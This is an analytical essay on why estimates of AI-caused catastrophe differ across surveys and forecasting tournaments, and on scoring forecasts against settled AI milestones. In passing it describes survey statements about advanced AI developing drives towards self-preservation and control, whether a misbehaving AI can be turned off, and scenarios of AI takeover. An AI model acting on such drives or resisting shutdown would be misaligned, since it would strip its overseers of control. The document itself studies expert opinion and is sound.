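The research group AI Impacts has questioned far more people than any of these. Its 2023 survey drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Roughly 40% of them gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

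### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years. Most of the difference from LEAP's 2% to 10% by 2100 comes from the Delphi study's broader definition of "catastrophic". LEAP's threshold of 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people. The Delphi threshold was any one of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would pass the financial threshold.

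The institute's panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. So a LEAP expert could expect a disaster that counts as catastrophic under the Delphi study's definition and still think it very unlikely that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. Many of those who gave written reasons disagreed about the step from the smaller disaster to the larger one. Some expected early accidents to lead to protective rules before a disaster on the larger scale could happen.

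Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is more lenient than the tournament's, where the corresponding estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. They also warn that a 10% chance for each of 18 risks does not make at least one catastrophe nearly certain, since the same events could cause several of them. Different experts may also have pictured different kinds of harm when they rated the same risk.

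The summit's question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which could leave everybody alive. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely and might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. These two could expect the same future and still give different percentages.

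Each LEAP figure assumes a particular speed of progress, so neither is a forecast of what will happen. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities would combine the figures into 4% if they gave rapid progress a 25% chance, or 8% if they gave it a 75% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the previous round, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, by 2050. The typical panel member therefore probably expects slower progress than the rapid case assumes.

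Assumptions about when AGI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between the tournament's two groups. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave 1%, up from the 0.225% chance they had earlier given of AI causing extinction. The AI experts gave 6%, up from 2%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before. The comparison is rough because the later question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause.

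The choice of average also affects the results. The Delphi figures are means and the others in the table are medians. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%. The summit attendees' median was 25% but their mean was 34%, because a few gave very high answers.

People leave out many of these details when they quote the results. Saeri and colleagues, for example, write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave roughly a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. That was the median of 29 AI experts, and the 88 superforecasters in the same tournament gave about an eighth of that.

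### Who gets invited and who answers

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked two groups of experts almost the same question. In 2022, the tournament's median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. In 2026, after years of fast improvement in AI, the median LEAP expert gave 10%, even when told to assume that rapid progress would continue to 2030. It seems more likely that the institute had recruited a different sort of expert than that experts had become less worried. Only 30 AI experts answered in 2022, while LEAP's much larger panel includes many prominent economists and policy specialists.

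The tournament's experts had unusually close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members see AI as one of the greatest dangers. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader quotes these figures from the tournament's full report in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 42% figure covers experts on every risk in the tournament, so the share among AI experts may have been higher or lower.

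About 51% of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another reader suggests that the two groups joined for different reasons. Superforecasters already do this kind of exercise in their spare time. Spending months debating human extinction with strangers is an odd choice for an expert, and the experts who do it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The reader proposes a good test, which is to invite academics who work on unrelated subjects and see whether those who accept also give high estimates.

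The Forecasting Research Institute chose the concerned group in its 2023 study partly because they were worried about AI. It found them through staff at the foundation Open Philanthropy and through the effective altruism community, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. This suited a study that needed people who disagreed, but it means that the group's 20% estimate is not evidence of what AI experts in general think.

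The same goes for the summit's 25%. The organisers invited people who work on existential risk, and few people do that for a living if they think the risk is negligible. One attendee complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their outlook, given them influential essays to read and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. Even so, the survey is better evidence of what this community believes than of how large the risk is.

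A survey that invites everyone in a field can still overstate how many are worried if worried people are more likely to reply. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe, and that 20% of them answer but only 6% of the others do. The survey will get 60 answers from worried people and 42 from the rest. The response rate is about 10%, which is normal for such surveys, but worried people make up 59% of the answers and only 30% of the field. The survey could also understate worry, if people who were annoyed by the subject were the keenest to reply. Organisers can't tell which has happened from the answers alone. They would have to follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply and compare them with those who did.

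Superforecasters are a selected group too. There are few of them, and they have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their opinions aren't independent either.

One result of the tournament gives the superforecasters at most weak support. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar reports that those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts at predicting other participants only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. People who are good at predicting others' answers also seem to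 be more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are more accurate over 80 years.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. This suggests that part of the disagreement has little to do with AI. Someone whose estimate for AI is near one end of the range could check whether their estimates for other dangers are near the same end. If so, their estimate for AI may reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI alone are unlikely to change.

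### How the wording changes the answer

The largest measured distortion came from the format of a question. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When it asked for it in the form "1 in so many", the median was about 1 in 15 million. The first answer is about 750,000 times the second.

People seem to think of different numbers when asked for a percentage than when asked for odds. They see percentages in election forecasts and weather reports, where most figures lie between 5% and 95%, and odds of one in a million in connection with lotteries. The version with odds also included examples of very unlikely events, and one reader of the announcement thinks these examples affected the answers more than the format did. Either way, most of the public evidently had no settled figure in mind, and many may have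 wanted only to say that extinction was possible but unlikely.

Nobody has shown that experts are immune to the same effect. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought it mattered less in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change the estimates a lot. If the format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor only a thousandth as large as the one for the public, their 0.38% would become about 0.0005%.

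A person can test their own estimate by restating it as a more familiar chance. A 20% risk is a little more likely than rolling a six on one die. A 0.12% risk is about 1 in 830, which is a little more likely than getting ten heads in a row. Someone who is comfortable with their figure in one form but surprised by it in the other has learned that they don't hold it very firmly.

Experts can also misunderstand what a question asks. In LEAP's first rounds, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, say each description was closest to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

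Two readers pointed out that the probability an expert gives to rapid progress is different from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to see it even if it doesn't. She should then expect 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%, or 34%, of the panel to choose "rapid". Another expert could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still answer 23%, because he thinks many of his colleagues are easily impressed.

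The institute had a good reason for asking in this way. In 2030 it can count the panel's votes and score the predictions, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It accepted the criticism and corrected its report, but that could not change the answers already given. At least one superforecaster said he had mistakenly answered the simpler question, and nobody knows how many others did. Using the 23% to combine LEAP's two catastrophe figures into one would mean relying on a probability that the panel never gave.

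### Whether the doubters know less

Some people who worry about AI suspect that sceptical researchers have never studied the arguments that it is dangerous. Field tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Field asked them to rate how far they agreed with nine statements, not to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

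The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

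These clusters overlap more than you would expect from their labels. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, since a person can think that others exaggerate a risk and still take it seriously.

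Many respondents were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the claim that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain others, such as keeping themselves running. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks are overstated. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

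Field thinks this suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried went on to study the subject. People who believe in astrology know far more of its vocabulary than people who don't, and that isn't evidence that astrology is true.

The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (−0.23 squared is about 0.05).

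A few safety researchers may account for most of that correlation. They made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Given the group's small size, this difference produces a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated. If being a safety researcher also had a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, multiplying the two would give a correlation of −0.2 between knowing about it and thinking the risks overstated across the whole sample, even if that knowledge made no difference among everyone else.

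If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, teaching people the arguments should make them more worried. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This was a weak test, since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text.

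The sceptics in the 2023 study spent eight weeks reading and debating the arguments, a much harder version of the test, and their estimates barely changed. Ignorance of the arguments therefore can't explain why their estimates stayed low. It may still explain the views of some researchers who have never come across those arguments.

None of these surveys recorded what safety researchers thought before they entered the field, so the surveys can't show that only people who were already worried study the subject. They also miss people who looked into the arguments, found them weak and went to work on something else, because those people now count as ordinary academics or engineers. A study that asked students for their views before they encountered the arguments, and again some years later, could show whether worried people choose the field or studying it makes people worried.

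Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. A sceptic could conclude that people fear AI because they don't know how it works, but would be making the same mistake of inferring a cause from a correlation. Both camps would do better to find out which part of the material they haven't studied themselves.

### What a split among experts can tell you

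Counting opinions won't show who is right, because the result depends on whose opinions the organisers collect. If 60 members of a panel put the risk at 0.1% and 40 put it at 20%, the median is 0.1%. If the organisers replace 11 of the doubters with people who put the risk at 20%, the median rises to 20%, although nothing about AI has changed. A figure halfway between two panels has the same weakness, because it depends on which panels were chosen.

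A split in opinion counts against extreme confidence. Someone's own reasoning might put the risk of extinction by 2100 at one in a million. If they allow a 10% chance that the tournament's AI experts were right to say 3%, their overall estimate should be about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times higher. To keep that estimate below two in a million, they would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the experts were wrong. Nothing in these surveys could justify that much certainty. The experts' links to effective altruism are a reason to discount their opinion, but not to treat it as almost certainly worthless.

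The same reasoning applies to someone who is 99% sure of extinction. If they allow a 10% chance that the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, their own estimate falls to about 89%, and the chance of survival they give humanity rises from 1% to about 11%.

The split gives people with less extreme views less reason to change their estimates. By the same calculation, someone at 20% who gave the superforecasters' figure a weight of 10% would come down only to 18%. Someone at 0.12% who gave the AI experts' figure the same weight would go up to 0.4%, which more than triples their estimate but leaves them a sceptic. Both would move much further with a weight of 50%. How much weight a group deserves depends on how reliable its members are, which a survey of their opinions doesn't measure.

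## Testing forecasters on questions that have been settled

You can only measure how reliable forecasters are on questions whose answers are known. None of these can be about human extinction, but people in both camps have also forecast how fast AI would improve, how much money it would make and what it would be able to do within a few years. Anyone can now check many of those forecasts against what happened.

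### How to score a forecast

Good forecasters are calibrated, so about 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen. They also discriminate, meaning they give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. In a city where it rains on half the days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

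The most common measure, the Brier score, reflects both skills, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls calibration and resolution. For each question, the forecast is a number p between 0 and 1, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score uses only the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

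logarithmic score = average of ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Here too a perfect forecaster scores 0, but worse forecasts give larger negative numbers.

Suppose the sky looks wet on five mornings out of ten, and it rains on four of those days. It also rains on one of the five days that look dry. Three people forecast the weather each morning:

| Forecaster | Wet-looking days | Dry-looking days | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
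|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Omar | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Lena | 99% | 1% | 0.20 | −0.93 |

Mia and Omar are both calibrated, but only Omar discriminates. Lena sorts the days as well as Omar does but is far too confident. She still beats Mia on the Brier score, because the penalty for a single mistake is at most 1. She comes last on the logarithmic score, because the penalty has no limit, and someone who calls an event impossible gets a score of minus infinity if it happens.

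The difference between Brier and logarithmic scores matters for rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a person who gave it one chance in a thousand and a person who gave it one in a million both get Brier scores of almost exactly 1, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −13.8.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Mia thinks rain is 70% likely, she can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if she says 70% and a worse 0.30 if she rounds up to 100%.

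The logarithmic score also connects a forecasting record to Bayes' rule, because the difference between two forecasters' scores gives a likelihood ratio. Omar's total over the ten days is 1.93 better than Mia's, and e raised to the power 1.93 is about 6.9, so the weather that occurred was about 6.9 times as probable under Omar's forecasts as under Mia's. Dividing Omar's probability for each day's actual weather by Mia's and multiplying the ten results gives the same number.

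Forecasters' scores are comparable only when they answer the same questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives error scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of ordinary forecasters. But someone could get a lower error score than either group by predicting every day that it won't rain in the Sahara, because that question is easier.

### Keeping your own record

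People who don't use a scoring rule tend to grade themselves generously. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true. Luu, a blogger who graded the old predictions of well-known futurists, checked a list that an article had cited for this claim and found that only 7% were correct. Some of that gap comes from judgement calls about vague predictions, but it's too wide to come from those alone. Luu found that people with poor records seldom examined their past mistakes, while the more accurate ones tended to learn from them. A high percentage of correct predictions doesn't prove skill, though. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100% in Luu's grading, largely by making very cautious predictions and betting against other people's rash ones.

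You can keep a more honest record as follows:

1. Write each question so that a stranger could settle it, with a deadline and the source that will supply the answer.
2. Write down your probability, the date and your main reason before you look at other people's forecasts.
3. Next to it, write what a simple rule would predict, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue".
4. Settle every question at its deadline, including those you'd rather forget.
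5. Work out your average score and the simple rule's score on the same questions.
6. Group your forecasts by probability and count how often the events in each group happened.
7. Note the direction of each mistake, for example whether AI moved faster or slower than you expected.

Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated person makes 20 independent forecasts at 80%, 16 will come true on average, but 13 or 19 easily could. With 100 such forecasts, the number would usually be between 72 and 88. It can take fewer forecasts to see whether someone's probabilities tend to be too high or too low, provided the questions don't all depend on the same thing.

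### The tournament's settled questions

The XPT, the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, had 172 questions, 38 of which could be settled by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th and could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, with a score that would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

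But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, because people's errors partly cancelled out. There was weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule but none that it beat the trend rule.

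Superforecasters and experts both overestimated how quickly climate technology would progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

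They expected too little of AI. Three of the AI questions concerned standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would perform well enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which happened in July 2025. The two groups had given these probabilities to what actually occurred:

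| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the last column and get about 65. The combined chance of the four results would be about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters'. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would now favour the experts on AI by 65 to 1.

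### Why 65 to 1 is too strong

The four results weren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. In the extreme case, all four depended only on whether language models were about to improve quickly, so they would count as a single success. If the experts gave that improvement a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%, the ratio would be 2.5. The real ratio is probably between 2.5 and 65, and closer to 2.5.

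The comparison also covers only AI questions, which were singled out after the answers were known. The superforecasters were closer to the truth on both hydrogen and carbon capture. In each field the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood AI better, or they may just have shared a tendency among specialists to expect fast change in their own field.

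Even if the 65 to 1 ratio were genuine, it would compare two sets of forecasts about test scores, which concern how fast AI improves rather than whether advanced AI would be dangerous. The ratio doesn't measure how much more likely those scores were in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one, so multiplying the sceptics' odds of catastrophe, 1 to 832, by 65 to get a risk of 7% would be a mistake.

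Fast progress can still affect someone's estimate of the risk if the estimate depended on progress being slow. Suppose a sceptic gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if progress is rapid and 0.1% if it isn't, so her overall estimate is about 0.6%. Evidence that favours rapid progress by 2.5 to 1 raises its probability to 22% and her overall estimate to 1.2%. Evidence that favours it by 65 to 1 would raise her overall estimate to 4.4%. No amount of evidence about speed could raise it above 5%, because that is her estimate of the risk if progress is rapid.

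### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

More recent forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, the LEAP panel predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The error is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems. One reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model by only two.

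In the panel's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, members forecast AI's "time horizon" on software tasks. The research organisation METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, and the time horizon is the length of the longest tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours. That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

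In 2022, superforecasters expected less of AI than experts did. In this round, the median superforecaster expected an 8-hour horizon by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 more than experts had. They seem to have learned from being too cautious, which is some evidence of good judgement even though their earlier AI forecasts were poor.

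Checking forecasts before their deadline tends to make cautious forecasters look worse than they are, because "Will this happen by December?" can be answered yes in March but usually can't be answered no until December. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scored ten forecasts for the year. In January the author had given AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and several systems got full marks on it in July. The author had given AI about a 20% chance of producing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal or conference, and thinks it has now done this "in spirit", though perhaps not the writing. No AI had yet organised a wedding for 100 guests, which was another of the 20% forecasts.

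Overall, the author judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, but didn't think this should automatically raise the probability of more extreme events, because the milestones were easy to specify and such tasks are easier for AI. The same problem applies to using these results to predict an AI takeover.

### How the concerned have done

Being worried about AI doesn't seem to stop people from forecasting its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of them thought that machines able to do every human job would have more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the outcomes as follows:

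| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
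| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They were close on most of the tests, but they predicted about half the actual revenue and over three times the actual public concern. People who thought human-level machines would come by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. Two people can disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world because one of them thinks test scores are poor evidence of how well AI does real work. If they both expect the same scores next year, questions about those scores can't show which of them is right.

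*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made more ambitious claims. It describes AI taking over programming and then becoming superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans, during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. The authors included many details that could turn out wrong, accepting that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.

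*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the speed of real events with the speed predicted in the project's story, AI 2027. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story was published, and the story predicted that it would reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. It took about six months, until October, so on this measure events moved at roughly a third of the predicted speed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Across all its numerical predictions, the project concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project expected growth in computing power to slow, which would delay the leap further.

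The 65% is an average across categories, which keeps computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. But the update also dropped some older predictions, including the 2025 test scores, where progress on SWE-bench had been much slower than forecast. Part of the apparent acceleration may come from that change.

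AI 2027's authors deserve credit for publishing checkable numbers and admitting misses. They expected much more public attention to AI by 2026, and they predicted that China would merge its AI projects under state control, which doesn't seem to have happened. But they chose the measures and graded the results themselves. The scenario also doesn't give probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score. Working out how strongly a 65% pace supports their view would require predictions for the same measures from someone who expected slow progress.

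A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noticed that people can check what the scenario says about test scores and revenue. But the scenario's danger depends on whether an AI's goals are safe, and nobody yet has a comparable way to measure that.

### Dates that keep moving

People who forecast when something will happen can avoid being wrong by moving the date. In 2001, Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In 2016, he expected this by about 2029. He had pushed the date back 18 years over those 15 years, so by Luu's account the event was further away than it had been in 2001.

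Moving a date can also be the right response to evidence. *AI 2027* moved its dates later during 2025, when progress was slower than it had forecast, and slightly earlier in 2026. In February 2026, about 2,000 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to the scorecard *Situational Awareness*. The scorecard also reports that experts' median dates moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2034, someone who gave a median of 2033 in 2026 won't be clearly wrong, because they also gave a 50% chance that it would come later.

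A fairer test is to keep every old forecast and score the probabilities it implied for dates that have passed. Someone who gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2025 would get a Brier score of 0.09 if it hadn't arrived, whatever date they predict now. Frequent changes of date suggest poor judgement only if their direction is predictable. A forecaster who can already tell that their date will be later next year should move it now.

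### The Olympiad forecasts

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano looked for a prediction they disagreed on. They settled on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more.

He also said beforehand that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI advances extremely fast once it nears human level, from 30% to about 50%. Yudkowsky would also gain one bit of credit, meaning that an onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much, since 16% is twice 8%. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1.

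In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Christiano later agreed that the answer was yes. The wording could have caused a dispute, because Yudkowsky had talked about AI having the technical ability by the end of 2025, while one version of the challenge required developers to release their system publicly before the contest. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano recommended counting any AI built before the contest that could win gold.

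It is doubtful that Yudkowsky's success justifies an update by a factor of two. One reader thought 1.05 was more reasonable because neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable. He said he was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, so he would have lost very little if it hadn't happened.

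The contest was a noisy test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. With a different set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold. Christiano had also given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and the gold-medal systems in 2025 did not solve it. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that question.

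The result also doesn't favour one camp over the other, since both men take the danger from AI seriously. But Yudkowsky's 16% was a better forecast than the 2.3% from the tournament's superforecasters or the 8.6% from its experts. Someone whose low estimate of the risk depends on the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI improves should give that some weight.

### One person's record

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) uses a longer stretch of Yudkowsky's record to argue that nobody should give special weight to his near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

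In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using a deep insight to write an AI that improves itself and soon transforms the world. Hanson thought computing power and data mattered more, and progress since then has fit his view better, although he didn't foresee today's methods either. Garfinkel saw these cases as evidence that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

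Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a complete list would reflect better on Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was also only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction. In comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel later accepted that the post hadn't properly defended its conclusion about how much to defer and should have explained how he chose the examples. He still thought the nanotechnology case was revealing, because few 20-year-olds start an organisation to stop a technology they expect to kill everyone within about a decade.

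The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often just made no large claims. Yudkowsky took AI risk seriously long before most people did, and many others have since moved towards his view. Ngo also worried about punishing people for saying what they personally think. Someone who reports a cautious blend of other people's opinions will make fewer embarrassing errors but also contribute fewer ideas.

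Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker doesn't make someone's probabilities unusually accurate, which seems right. Ngo gives good reasons to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but they don't help anyone decide whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Garfinkel's list of failures doesn't settle that either, because calculating someone's calibration requires their successes as well, and Yudkowsky's Olympiad forecast would now be one of them. A critic could also make a damning list of AI results that the sceptics thought unlikely, but it would leave out their successes too.

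### From short-range skill to the year 2100

Even a complete and excellent forecasting record would be only indirect evidence about 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-range events that stand in for the long-range outcome are hard to find. Tournament questions also have to be precise enough to settle. "Will people keep control of systems more capable than themselves?" is too vague, unlike "Will this country enter a recession next year?"

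The Forecasting Research Institute used the 2022 tournament to check whether accurate short-range forecasters hold different views about the long run. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither camp can therefore claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

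This result makes a strong connection unlikely, but there could still be a weak one. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. The score on 38 questions is also a rough measure of skill, which weakens the observed correlation. If only half the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, and the study would probably have missed it.

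The type of question matters too. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so the rule of always predicting no change scored well. That rule would also put the chance of human extinction at zero every year, and it would score perfectly until extinction happened. A sceptic with a good record on such questions has shown that they don't raise false alarms, but not that they would recognise a real danger. Similarly, a concerned person who has correctly predicted rapid progress in AI hasn't shown that they can judge how it will affect people.

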